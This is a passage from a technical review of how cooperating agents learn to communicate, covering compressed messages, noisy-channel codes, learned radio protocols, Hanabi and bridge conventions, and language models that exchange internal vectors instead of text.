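| IC3Net | +6% (0 to +13) | 37 times fewer | +4% (−17 to +29) | 25 times fewer |
| TarMAC | −6% (−11 to −1) | 12 times fewer | +50% (−3 to +99) | 17 times fewer |
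| Transformer | 0% (0 to 0) | 182,000 times fewer | −10% (−12 to −8) | 7,600 times fewer |

The savings are large and consistent, but the effect on success is much less clear. Across all six tasks in the study, 26 of the 30 intervals include zero. Of the other four, two show gains and two show losses. One of the gains, a 467% improvement for IC3Net in football, has an interval of 12% to 428%, which doesn't contain 467%. The study supports the claim that agents rarely need 32 bits per number, but it doesn't show that shorter messages make them better at the task.

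The transformer's junction result is also suspicious because a 182,000-fold reduction leaves less than one five-thousandth of a bit per number. The agents sent almost nothing and did just as well. Either a few rare messages carried everything that mattered, or the transformer didn't need messages in this task. A run without messages would distinguish these explanations, but the study doesn't report one.

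In the pursuit task, MAGIC with DDCL used about as many bits as MAGIC with every number rounded to 4 bits, and succeeded about 2.6 times as often. This is the best evidence in the study that choosing precision case by case helps. In the junction task, however, TarMAC did better with 4-bit rounding than with DDCL, though the rounded version used more bits. Some of the bit counts are also hard to believe. The table implies that TarMAC used about 17 times as many bits with 8-bit rounding as with 32-bit numbers, when it should use a quarter as many.

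### How much return a few messages lose

DDCL starts from a vector and shortens it. *RGMComm* instead fixes the number of symbols and lets two observations share one if they call for the same actions from the other agents.

For each observation of the sender, the method lists the expected return of every action in every situation that the other agents might be in. It then groups observations whose lists point in similar directions and gives each group one symbol. If $\epsilon$ is the average cosine distance between these lists and the centre of their group, the paper proves that

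$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi, g) \le O\!\left(\sqrt{\epsilon}\; n\, Q_{\max}\right),$$

where $J(\pi^*)$ is the best average return with full information, $J(\pi, g)$ is the best return with the messages, $n$ is the number of agents, and $Q_{\max}$ is the length of the longest list. More symbols allow tighter groups, so $\epsilon$ falls and the bound shrinks.

The paper illustrates this with a small game. Agent 2 makes one of four equally likely observations and can send one bit. Agent 1 makes one of two observations and picks one of two actions. The payoffs for agent 1's first observation are:

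| Agent 2 observes | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 53.2 | 4.5 | 58.5 | 0.3 |
| Action 2 | 42.9 | 1.2 | 64.0 | 16.1 |

The cosine distances are small between A and C (0.03) and between B and D (0.02), so A and C share one value of the bit and B and D share the other. When agent 1 hears "A or C", it takes action 1, which gives 53.2 + 58.5 = 111.7 over the two cases, against 106.9 for action 2. When it hears "B or D", it takes action 2, which totals 17.3. These choices lose 5.5 points in case C and 3.3 in case B. When agent 1 makes its other observation, sending only one bit loses no points.

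Averaged over all eight cases, the return is 33.3 without messages, 38.05 with one bit and 39.15 with full information, so one bit closes 81% of the gap. The paper's figure for one bit is 38.8 because of an addition error (53.2 + 58.5 is 111.7, not 117.5).

The bound is useful for deciding which observations should share a symbol, but less useful for deciding how many symbols an agent needs, because the $O$ notation omits a constant. It also compares the best possible policies, which training may not find.

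Using only two symbols, or one bit per message, RGMComm earned more reward than every baseline and came close to agents with full information in experiments with two, three and six predators. With more than four symbols, it did better than the agents with full information, whose larger input makes learning harder. The symbols were also fairly easy to interpret. In a small maze, agents tended to move down, up, right or left when they received symbols 0, 1, 2 or 3, respectively.

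These results are weaker than the theory. Each method ran with three seeds, and only one baseline sent continuous messages. Nobody tuned the baselines for these tasks, because their settings came from an earlier paper, with shared settings changed to match RGMComm's. RGMComm also learns its groups from a critic that has full information during training. A baseline that sent unconstrained continuous vectors and had the same training signal would show whether the symbols or the signal matters more.

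### Twelve bits over a noisy link

So far the number of bits has been the only limit. Suppose now that an agent has to name one of 4,096 positions, such as a cell on a 64×64 grid, and that the link flips 5% of bits at random. The position takes log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits. Claude Shannon's theory of communication gives the most information that each transmitted bit can reliably carry:

$$1 + 0.05\log_2 0.05 + 0.95\log_2 0.95 \approx 0.714.$$

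The limit is therefore 12/0.714 ≈ 17 transmitted bits. It applies on average to long streams of data, and a single short message can't reach it.

| Code | Bits sent | Position arrives intact |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 12 | 54% |
| Any code of 17 bits | 17 | At most 81% |
| Hamming code, in three blocks | 21 | 87% |
| Golay code | 23 | 97% |
| Each bit three times, majority vote | 36 | 92% |

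The 81% is the combined probability of the 32 most likely patterns of bit flips, which are no flip, the 17 single flips and 14 of the double flips. A decoder can allow for at most 32 patterns per position because there are 2¹⁷ strings of 17 bits, or 32 for each position.

Beating repetition is weak evidence that a learned code is good, because the Golay code, published in 1949, is already shorter and more reliable than repetition. It encodes 12 bits in 23 and corrects up to three flipped bits. No 23-bit code, learned or designed, can convey the position more reliably, because every one of the 2²³ possible strings is within three flips of exactly one Golay codeword.

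A learned code could still gain by giving more protection to the bits whose errors matter most. If the position consists of two six-bit coordinates, a flip in the first bit of a coordinate moves the target by 32 cells, and a flip in the last bit moves it by one. Suppose the sender again uses 36 bits, but repeats the first two bits of each coordinate five times, the middle two three times and the last two only once. The position now arrives intact 79% of the time instead of 92%, but the mean squared error in each coordinate falls from 9.9 to 2.3, which is much better for an agent that only needs to get close. An engineer could also write this code if someone knows which errors matter.

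*Learning-Based Physical Layer Communications for Multi-agent Collaboration* (2018) found that agents can learn this kind of unequal protection from reward. The conventional baseline, which used a standard code that turns four bits into seven, performed well when 5% of bits were flipped. At higher flip rates, learned messages overtook it after enough training, and at 20% the baseline got worse with more training.

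The result at a 20% flip rate makes sense, since a seven-bit code that corrects one flip delivers its four bits intact only 58% of the time. No code could have delivered all four reliably, because seven transmitted bits can reliably carry only about two bits at that rate. The learned messages dropped information that the task didn't need. With six-bit messages, they discarded almost 30% of the information about the state even without noise, and more with it. An engineer who knew that two bits were enough could have used a stronger code, so the experiment shows an advantage over sending everything, but not over every designed protocol.

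*Effective Communications* (2021) also reports a substantial gain from learning cooperation and communication together instead of separately. Vanneste and colleagues flipped bits in transit and found that this noise changes which training method works best.

### Phones that learn their own control signals

Radio networks are a natural place for learned signals because devices already use part of their capacity to coordinate. If two phones transmit to the same base station at the same time on the same frequency, the transmissions can collide and both may be lost. The rules for taking turns are called medium access control (MAC). Phones and base stations exchange short control messages, such as requests to send data and grants of time slots, and people define the meanings of these messages in standards.

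The room for improvement depends heavily on the traffic and on the engineered baseline. Suppose ten devices share one channel:

- If all ten always have data and each transmits at random 10% of the time, exactly one transmits in 0.9⁹ ≈ 39% of slots, and the rest go to waste.
- If all ten always have data and take fixed turns, they use every slot without sending any control messages.
- If only one device at a time has data, fixed turns use 10% of the slots. One request bit from each device and a grant that names one of them (3.3 bits) let the devices use nearly all the slots.

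A learned protocol that beats random access may still perform worse than a simple fixed schedule. Learned signals are worth testing mainly when traffic is irregular, and then against a request-and-grant protocol.

Valcarce and Hoydis (2020), in *Towards Joint Learning of Optimal MAC Signaling and Wireless Channel Access*, asked whether radios could learn an existing protocol as a step towards developing their own. The radios learned a signalling protocol that the researchers gave them, along with their own policy for when to transmit, and did better than expert systems. This is a good result for learned behaviour but isn't evidence for a learned language, because the meaning of the signals came from the target protocol. The improvement must therefore come from how the radios used that protocol.

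*The Emergence of Wireless MAC Protocols with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mota, Valcarce and colleagues, 2021) removes the target protocol. A base station and several devices exchange control messages with no agreed meaning, and have to learn both what the messages mean and when to transmit. The agents are trained with Lowe and colleagues' centralised-critic method. Separating the value of the new signals from the value of better timing would require training the same networks with the standard signals, at the same number of control bits, and comparing how much data each version delivers.

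Keshtiarast, Renaldi and Petrova (2024), in *Wireless MAC Protocol Synthesis and Optimization with Multi-Agent Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, moved learned access into ns-3, a detailed network simulator, and report better performance than existing protocols across a range of scenarios. Each node adapts its access rules to its local observations. As with Valcarce and Hoydis, the gain comes from learned transmission rules rather than a new vocabulary.

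A private vocabulary would also be a practical problem because a phone that enters a new cell has to understand its base station at once, whoever made either of them. Standards take a long time to write, and Valcarce and Hoydis describe the debates as often political, but every device that follows a standard gives the signals the same meaning. Two networks that learn their signals separately may give the same signal different meanings.

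### SANEmerg and the missing standard

In *SANEmerg*, Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two agents using data from a small 5G network. One agent watches the traffic from a phone and works out what the user needs, such as low delay for an online game or high speed for a film. It sends a message to the second agent, which decides how much radio capacity to allocate, aiming to meet the user's need without wasting energy.

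SANEmerg's messages are learned vectors. During training, the sender gives each number in the vector an importance score, and a penalty lowers the scores of numbers that don't help. When bandwidth drops, the sender transmits only the most important numbers, with no retraining. A second penalty limits how much information the message contains about the sender's observation. The penalty on importance scores resembles DDCL's penalty on message length, but SANEmerg removes numbers entirely, while DDCL shortens them.

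SANEmerg reached about 96% accuracy at 250 bits per second, while the baseline needed nearly 750 to reach its best accuracy, about 76%. The baseline follows Lin and colleagues' autoencoder method and has no limit on message size. The other three arms are versions of SANEmerg. The version with only the importance scores reached its best accuracy sooner than the baseline, but that accuracy was no higher, so most of the gain comes from the second penalty. Xiao and colleagues suggest that this penalty forces the sender to find simpler signals that generalise better.

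Xiao and colleagues motivate their work by arguing that protocols designed by people are increasingly unsuited to such networks, but they test no such protocol. A simple one would be easy to write. The data cover five applications, so naming one takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits. A three-bit label plus an eight-bit estimate of current traffic makes 11 bits, which a link of 250 bits per second could carry 22 times a second. The sender would still have to learn to recognise the application, but the message format would need no training. 5G networks already use numbered service classes for a similar purpose. The experiment shows that one learned vector code beats another, but not whether either is better than a label.

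Designed signals also remain part of plans for networks in which agents exchange learned vectors that represent meaning. *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026), a survey, describes such networks. Because the agents may have different background knowledge, they first use a protocol to negotiate a common basis for understanding each other.

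## Hanabi and bridge: learned signals against human conventions

Most of the radio experiments did not compare the learned code with a hand-designed baseline. The card games Hanabi and bridge have strong hand-designed codes, because people have spent many years refining conventions, which are agreements about what a signal means beyond its literal content. The rules also limit every player to the same short list of signals, so learned and hand-designed codes have equal message capacity.

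### Hints in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players that *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed as a benchmark. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team builds one stack per colour, from 1 to 5, and earns a point for every card on the stacks, so a perfect score is 25. Players hold their cards facing outwards, so they see everyone's cards except their own.

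On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of the team's eight hint tokens. To give a hint, the player chooses a teammate and a colour or rank, and points out all of that teammate's matching cards, as in "your first and third cards are red". At least one card must match. Discarding recovers a token. After three wrong plays, the game ends with a score of zero.

Hanabi hints convey too little information if players take them literally. Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints per game, from the eight initial tokens, up to 17 discards and four completed stacks. Identifying 25 cards by both colour and rank could take up to 50. People therefore infer the intention behind a hint. For example, a hint that singles out one card early in the game probably means "play this".

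A more advanced convention is the finesse. Suppose Ann tells Cem that he has a 2. Cem assumes that it is playable, but it is the red 2 and nobody has played the red 1. Bo, who plays before Cem, can see Cem's card and reasons that the hint makes sense only if he has the red 1 himself, probably as his newest card. He plays that card and Cem then plays the red 2, so one hint token has led to two successful plays.

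Hanabi can't be used to test whether vectors would work better than symbols, because its rules don't let players send vectors. Adding a channel for them would also ruin the game, because one message could tell a player their whole hand. There are 25 kinds of card, so a hand of four takes at most 4 × log₂ 25 ≈ 18.6 bits to describe, which fits into one single-precision number.

### Hat-coding

The strongest hand-designed code for three or more players comes from a puzzle in which people guess the colours of their own hats. *How to Make the Perfect Fireworks Display* (Cox et al., 2015) adapts it to five-player Hanabi, where everyone holds four cards. Each hint gives all four teammates a separate recommendation. Recommendations 0 to 3 mean "play your first, second, third or fourth card", and 4 to 7 mean "discard" the same cards. A fixed list of priorities determines the recommendation for any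 hand, so everyone who sees a hand assigns it the same number.

The player giving the hint adds up the four teammates' numbers and takes the remainder after dividing by 8. If the remainder is 0, 1, 2 or 3, the player gives a rank hint to the first, second, third or fourth teammate to the left, respectively. If it is 4, 5, 6 or 7, the player gives a colour hint to one of the same teammates, in the same order. Everyone has at least one card, so all eight kinds of hint are always available.

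Suppose the four numbers are 0, 4, 0 and 2. Their sum is 6, so the player gives a colour hint to the third teammate. All four teammates translate the hint back into 6, and each subtracts the numbers they can see.

| Teammate | Numbers this teammate sees | 6 minus their sum | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4, 0, 2 | 0 | Play first card |
| Second | 0, 0, 2 | 4 | Discard first card |
| Third | 0, 4, 2 | 0 | Play first card |
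| Fourth | 0, 4, 0 | 2 | Play third card |

When the sum is larger, the hint signals its remainder. If the teammates' numbers are 5, 6, 7 and 3, the sum is 21 and the hint signals 5. The third teammate sees 5 + 6 + 3 = 14, subtracts 14 from 5 to get −9, and adds 16 to get their own number, 7.

Choosing among eight hints conveys only 3 bits, but each of the four teammates gets 3 bits of personal advice, or 12 bits in total. This is possible because the hint encodes the sum, modulo 8, of four numbers, one for each teammate, and each teammate already knows the other three. With two players there is only one listener, so the advantage disappears.

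Advice can become outdated before a teammate acts on it. If two teammates both have a red 2 and are both advised to play it, the second play is a mistake. In Cox and colleagues' version, players therefore ignore advice to play a card if the team has played two or more cards since the hint, or if it has played one and already made two mistakes. This version averaged 23.00 points in a million simulated games. In a more complicated version, players use the numbers to narrow down the identity of a particular card in each hand, and they choose their own moves. It averaged 24.68 points and got a perfect score in about three quarters of games.

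Cox and colleagues believe that people could learn the simpler version of their hat-coding strategy with a little practice. *Hat-game strategies in Hanabi* (Quuxplusone, 2018) describes a later variant as friendly to bots. Will, a Hanabi player with a blog, writes that even players who like conventions tend to frown on hat-coding because they find it too strong and think it reduces the game to mathematics. People have thus designed a stronger code than the human conventions.

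### Scores by number of players

The table gives average scores when all players use the same program. SmartBot follows written rules in the style of human conventions, WTFWThat uses hat-coding, and ACHA and SAD learned to play through reinforcement learning. The search rows add a further method. *Improving Policies via Search in Cooperative Partially Observable Games* (Lerer, Hu and colleagues, 2020) introduced this method, in which a player simulates many continuations of each possible move, assuming the others follow a policy agreed beforehand, and then picks the best move.

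| Program | Code | 2 players | 3 players | 4 players | 5 players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmartBot | Human-style | 22.99 | 23.12 | 22.19 | 20.25 |
| WTFWThat | Hat-coding | 19.45 | 24.20 | 24.83 | 24.89 |
| WTFWThat with search | Hat-coding | n/a | 24.83 | 24.96 | 24.94 |
| ACHA | Learned | 22.73 | 20.24 | 21.57 | 16.80 |
| SAD | Learned | 24.08 | 23.99 | 23.81 | 23.01 |
| SAD with search | Learned | 24.61 | 24.61 | 24.49 | 23.91 |

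In Hanabi, learned codes score higher than hat-coding with two players but lower with three or more. The gap is widest with five players, where SAD with search scores 1.09 points below perfect and hat-coding with search scores 0.06 below. SAD's scores slightly overstate its typical performance because they come from the best of 13 training runs. With five players, the best run scored 23.01 and the average run scored 22.06.

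The learned results for three to five players date from 2020, but *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) still listed hat-coding with search as the best known method for those games. Some other hat-coding scores aren't comparable. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) notes that one well-known result was obtained without the rule against hints that match no cards, which gives players more hints to choose from.

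Hat-coding also slightly outscored simulated players who could see their own cards. Cox and colleagues simulated five players who cheat in this way and then follow simple rules. These players averaged 24.87, and Cox and colleagues wondered whether any legal strategy could do better. The hat-coding strategy WTFWThat averages 24.89, which is possible because the cheating players' rules for choosing moves were not optimal.

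With two players, part of the learned code's lead comes from better play rather than better signals. SAD beats SmartBot by 1.09 points without search. When both players search, SAD scores 24.61 and SmartBot 24.46, a lead of 0.15 points that is still more than ten times its standard error. Search can also change which hints players choose, so this comparison doesn't completely separate signalling from play, but it suggests that the human-style code was much less of a handicap than the scores without search imply.

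The two-player game now leaves little room for improvement. Chirra and colleagues found that IPPO, a standard algorithm, scores 24.53 out of 25 without search, the same as SAD when one player searches. *Scalable Online Planning via Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2021) found that a stronger search method added little in the normal game but clearly helped in a harder two-hint variant.

No reliable statistics exist on the best human Hanabi teams. Experienced players told Lerer and colleagues that top pairs might get perfect scores in 60% to 70% of two-player games, and SAD with search got them in 75.5%. Facebook AI (2019) reported that experienced players who evaluated the bot judged it better than elite human players. That judgement applies to the bot playing with copies of itself.

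### Why learners miss the hat code

Hanabi is hard for reinforcement learning because players communicate through ordinary moves. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) contrasts Hanabi with tasks that have a separate communication channel, through which methods such as DIAL can pass gradients.

Exploration creates another problem, since random moves also look like messages. Suppose one card in ten is playable, and a partner gives a particular hint only when it is. During training, the partner makes a random choice among ten moves 10% of the time. The hint then has a probability of 0.91 if the card is playable and 0.01 if it isn't, so the chance that a hinted card is playable is

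$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.91}{0.1 \times 0.91 + 0.9 \times 0.01} = 0.91.$$

Agents make random moves during training to explore, which makes it harder for teammates to infer what an action signals. The Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) avoids this problem by showing teammates both the action an agent took and the action it considered best. After training, agents always take the action they consider best, so they no longer need the additional input.

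Hu and Foerster tested the idea in a small game where two players can earn 8 points without communicating and 10 with a perfect code. Ordinary Q-learning averaged about 9.5, and adding the preferred action raised this to 9.97. In Hanabi, SAD helped most with five players, raising the average from 21.18 to 22.06, and made no significant difference with three.

SAD still doesn't find anything as good as hat-coding. Hu and Foerster suggest that this may be because SAD doesn't explicitly explore different conventions. Hat-coding is especially hard to reach by small steps because the player giving the hint and all four listeners have to change what a hint means at the same time. If only two of them switched, the team would probably do worse than before. A designer can avoid this problem by writing the whole code at once.

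### Learned agents with strangers and people

Bard and colleagues paired ten separately trained two-player ACHA agents with one another. Each scored 20 or more with a copy of itself, but scores fell sharply in mixed pairs, some of which got almost nothing. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) reports scores of 0 to 5 points for such pairs. One agent used colour hints to mean that the fourth card was safe to discard, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play. A misunderstanding can lose the pair a life, and losing three lives reduces its score to zero.

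Researchers have since nearly eliminated this drop between copies in the two-player game. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, reward agents for keeping their choices random during training, which discourages arbitrary conventions. They prove that if this reward is strong enough, an idealised form of training reaches the same policy from any starting point.

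But agreement between copies doesn't make a code understandable to anyone else. Chirra and colleagues tested two-player agents with two kinds of human-like partner. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues built the first kind from a large collection of human games for *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025). The second is Will-Hanabi, a bot from the player community that follows the written conventions of the H-Group, a group of experienced players. Paired with copies of themselves, these partners score 23.80 and 21.05.

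| Agent | With itself | With other runs | With bots trained on human games | With Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| IPPO with high entropy | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, H-Group conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
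| Hybrid (GPT-6 Astra), H-Group conventions | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

High entropy raised the score between agents from different training runs from 15.63 to 24.43 but hardly helped with Will-Hanabi. Off-belief learning, which trains agents to interpret earlier moves as if a fixed reference policy had made them, played well with the bots trained on human games but badly with Will-Hanabi. An agent can therefore cope with typical human play without knowing a particular group's conventions.

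The Claude rows come from a language model that had two hours to write and test a Hanabi program, which then played without the model. When the model was given a description of the H-Group's beginner conventions, its program scored 20.25 with Will-Hanabi, close to that bot's score with itself. The programs could also carry out the finesse, but they were weaker than the neural networks when playing with copies of themselves. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write code that draws all the right conclusions from a long history of moves.

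The hybrid trains a neural network by self-play, with an extra term that rewards it for matching the written program's moves. It scored only 0.20 points lower than high-entropy IPPO when paired with itself, and 17.56 points higher when paired with Will-Hanabi. This is the best evidence in Hanabi that a freely learned two-player code is only slightly better than the human one. The advantage of freely learned agents over bots that follow human conventions seems to come mostly from skilful play, which a network can combine with a code that others know.

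Tests with real people are rarer. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), two AI agents played two-player games with anonymous strangers, as did human experts with more than 500 hours of experience each. Both agents outscored the experts overall, but the experts had a clear lead when their partners were also experts. The groups were small and the standard errors large. The agents drew on human play, so the result doesn't show that people can understand a code that agents invented on their own.

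### Bidding in bridge

In bridge, two pairs play against each other, and each player has 13 cards. Before play, an auction sets how many tricks one pair must win and which suit, if any, is trumps. A bid combines a level from 1 to 7 with one of four suits or "no trump", which makes 35 possible bids. Each bid must be higher than the previous one, and players can also pass or double. The last bid becomes the contract. A bid of 4♥, for example, is a promise to win ten of the thirteen tricks with hearts as trumps.

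Partners use bids to describe their hands, but each of the 35 bids must be higher than the last, so every bid leaves fewer for later. Suppose the opponents always pass and the dealer makes the first bid. There are seven bids below 2♥, and the partners can use or skip each one, so 2⁷ = 128 different auctions can end in 2♥. That gives both partners together 7 bits. There are 2¹⁷ = 131,072 auctions that end in 4♥, or 17 bits, but the pair then has to win two more tricks. If the opponents also bid, the partners have fewer bids left to use.

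A bridge player who sees only their own 13 cards doesn't know which 13 of the other 39 their partner has. There are about 8.1 billion possible hands, so identifying the partner's takes about 33 bits, far more than an ordinary auction can carry. Human bidding systems therefore give some bids artificial meanings. After an opening bid of 1NT (one no trump), many pairs use 2♣ to ask whether the opener has four hearts or four spades, regardless of the bidder's clubs.

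As in Hanabi, this comparison can't include vector messages, because two single-precision numbers could describe a partner's whole hand and the auction would lose most of its purpose.

### Learned bidders against WBridge5

The early study *Automatic Bridge Bidding Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) taught deep networks to bid without a human system, in auctions limited to between two and five bids. All of its deep networks did better than WBridge5, a free bridge program that has won several world computer championships and, according to the paper, uses some human bidding conventions.

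Later studies let the opponents bid too. In a team match, two tables get the same cards, and the learned pair holds one side's cards at the first table and the other side's at the second. International Match Points (IMPs) compress the difference in points so that a single deal can't decide the match. The results table gives the average lead over WBridge5, with standard errors where the studies report them. Most of the figures come from *A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (2024).

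| System | Starting point | IMPs per board | Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | No human bidding | +0.41 ± 0.27 | 64 |
| Tian and colleagues | No human bidding | +0.63 ± 0.22 | 1,000 |
| Rong and colleagues | Human experts' bids | +0.25 | 64 |
| Lockhart and colleagues | Imitation of WBridge5 | +0.85 | 10,000 |
| 2024 baseline | Examples of a standard human system | +1.24 | 1,000 |

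Rong and colleagues (2019), in *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on human experts' bids and then improved it by self-play. Their lead of 0.25 IMPs is hard to interpret without an error range. Tian and colleagues' standard error implies that results vary by about 7 IMPs from board to board, so a match of 64 boards would have a standard error of about 0.9. (Gong and colleagues' much smaller error suggests that "games" may not mean single boards in every row.)

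Tian and colleagues (2020) achieved the best result for a system without human bidding in *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information*. Their search method changes both partners' policies at once, because changing one partner's code alone usually makes a pair worse. Their baseline without the search led WBridge5 by 0.29 ± 0.22, and a version trained for two days with the search on 1% of games led by 0.44 ± 0.21. The difference is too small to prove that the search helped. More search made the system stronger against ten other learned bidders but slightly weaker against WBridge5, so a single opponent is an imperfect measure of a bidding code.

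The two highest-scoring systems began with a human-style code. The 2024 baseline learned from examples of Standard American Yellow Card, a common human bidding system, before improving by reinforcement learning. These results suggest that human conventions are a good starting point, but the systems also differ in their algorithms and amount of training. Training one algorithm with and without a human-style code at the start would test whether the code helps.

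A bridge program that starts without sensible bids can lose heavily. In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), language models designed bidding programs in five separate runs. One program gave suit bids a positive value with no upper limit, so its auctions climbed to thirteen-trick contracts that it couldn't make. It lost more than 5,000 points per board to WBridge5, even though it usually beat the same program without search.

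A lead over WBridge5 also doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from a better code. In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) came closest to separating the code from the judgement behind it. They trained a network to imitate WBridge5, improved it with further training, and tested it as a partner for both WBridge5 and itself. Before further training, the network was slightly worse than WBridge5 in both roles, by 0.12 and 0.11 IMPs. Afterwards, every version was a better partner for WBridge5 than another copy of WBridge5 was.

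On a subset of deals with less scope for interesting bidding, the best scores were +0.37 IMPs when both partners were learned agents and +0.24 when one was WBridge5. Replacing one player achieved about two thirds of the gain from replacing both, even though the remaining WBridge5 player knew only the old conventions. Much of the improvement must therefore come from choosing better bids within conventions that both partners understood, rather than from inventing new ones.

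Part of a learned pair's lead may also come from opponents misreading its bids. Human bridge players are entitled to ask what their opponents' bids mean, but a neural network cannot readily explain its own. Researchers could test how much of the lead remains by giving WBridge5 a description of the learned code before a match.

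## Language-model agents: text, internal vectors and trained codes

The best bridge bidders first learned from human-style bidding and then improved their play. Agents built on large language models also start with a human code, English, which is far larger than a bidding system. Each model learned it from text before joining a team, so two models from different companies can exchange messages without inventing a language. In Hanabi, separately trained agents misunderstood each other because their messages had arbitrary meanings, but this is much less of a problem for language models.

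Language-model agents now communicate either in discrete text or by copying continuous internal vectors from one model into another. New learned codes have become rare. Bae and colleagues' LMAC falls outside this comparison because its language model only wrote the protocol, and trained networks played the game.

### What a model can send instead of text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. Dozens of layers then transform this vector, and its value after any layer is called a hidden state. Each layer also stores a key vector and a value vector for each token in the key-value (KV) cache, which the model uses to process later tokens. To write a token, the model converts its last hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary and picks one. The text therefore leaves out most of what the model computed,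 including the probabilities of the tokens it did not pick.

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) reviews 18 works on sending these internal vectors, including one survey. Of the other 17, nine send KV caches and most of the rest send hidden states. The simplest way to deliver a cache is to put it in front of the receiver's own, so the receiver continues as if it had processed the sender's text. Other methods add the sender's hidden states to the receiver's, or train a small network to merge the two. Twelve of the 17 assume that the sender and receiver are the same model, because networks with different weights represent the same content with different numbers.

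The main practical attraction is speed, since the sender doesn't have to write a message and the receiver doesn't have to process it again. Liu points out that this only helps if the time saved exceeds the time needed to transfer and insert the vectors. Caches are large. In Qwen3-8B, which several of these studies use, each token adds 36 layers × 2 vectors × 1,024 numbers, or about 1.2 million bits at 16 bits per number. The cache for 200 tokens takes 2.4 seconds to send at 100 megabits per second, but almost no time to move within one computer. Published speed-ups over text range from 2 to 24 times, but they were measured on different hardware and against different baselines.

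### Counting the bits

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits, so a 200-token message carries at most about 3,300 bits. A single hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits nominally holds 65,536 bits, about 20 times as much. Liu compares one token (about 15 bits) with one hidden state (over 40,000 bits), which makes the gap look much wider, but agents rarely send a single token. *StateBridge* (2026) instead counts a whole message, and gets about 1,101 bits for 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 150,000.

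Ordinary text carries much less information than its limit because much of it is predictable. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how well several models predicted ordinary passages. Qwen3-8B had a perplexity of 14.94, so it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. That is 3.9 bits per token, or about 780 bits for 200 tokens. This overstates the useful content, since a message can be surprising without being relevant. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) therefore proposes measuring how many bits each token of a summary carries about the source text.

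The vectors' capacity is also nominal. Liu cites a method that compresses caches five to six times with negligible loss of accuracy. Researchers could test text and vectors at equal capacity by rounding a hidden state to fit into 3,300 bits, about 0.8 bits per number, or by allowing the text to run to 4,000 tokens. None of the main comparisons of text and vectors does either, so the evidence on whether the gains remain at equal capacity is indirect.

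### Messages from the wrong question

A useful check is to give the receiver a message the sender produced for a different question. If accuracy stays the same, the message's content didn't matter. Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, ran this check on three methods that send KV caches. In one task, the sender saw four made-up facts, each linking two random seven-letter strings. The receiver got one string and had to pick its partner from four options, so guessing gives 25%. The percentages below combine three runs of 500 questions.

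| Method | Models | Right message | Wrong question's message | Facts as text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | Same | 100% | 11% | 100% |
| KVComm, selected layers only | Same | 32% | 23% | 99.8% |
| Cache-to-Cache (C2C) | Different | 23% | 23% | 99.8% |

LatentMAS passes on the facts perfectly. When the receiver gets a message meant for another question, its accuracy falls below guessing because it usually follows that question's facts. C2C, which uses a trained network to translate between two models, shows no detectable transfer.

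Cheng and colleagues put the facts directly into the receiver's prompt to check that the task was solvable, so the last column doesn't test a text protocol. It does show that the task needs little capacity. With a 26-letter alphabet, the eight strings contain at most 8 × 7 × log₂ 26 ≈ 263 bits, which fit easily into a short text, and the extra capacity of a KV cache can't improve on a perfect score.

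The results were very different on school mathematics and science questions that the receiver could answer alone. Across three sizes of Qwen3, giving the receiver another question's cache changed accuracy by at most 1.5 points. Cheng and colleagues could rule out an effect as large as 2.8 points, the average gain over text reported for LatentMAS. On medical exam questions, replacing the cache with zeros lowered accuracy by 14.7 points, but replacing it with another question's cache lowered it by only 0.4. The receiver seems to have needed a well-formed cache more than the information in it. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026), a separate audit, also concludes that overall scores don't show what a latent message contributes.

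### The same draft as text and as vectors

*Draft-KV* (Wu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of text and vectors. It first reports the same problem with C2C, where communication raised accuracy by up to 15.4 points but swapping in the wrong message changed it by less than half a point. Most of the gain came from training the connection between the models.

In the paper's own method, the sender writes a draft answer, and a small trained network passes the keys and values from that draft to the receiver, which is a different model. In a comparison arm, the receiver gets the same draft as text. The table shows accuracy in percent when the sender is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the receiver is a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In the first three benchmarks both models get the same question, and in the last two each gets only part of the evidence.

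| Benchmark | Receiver alone | Sender alone | Draft as text | Draft as vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
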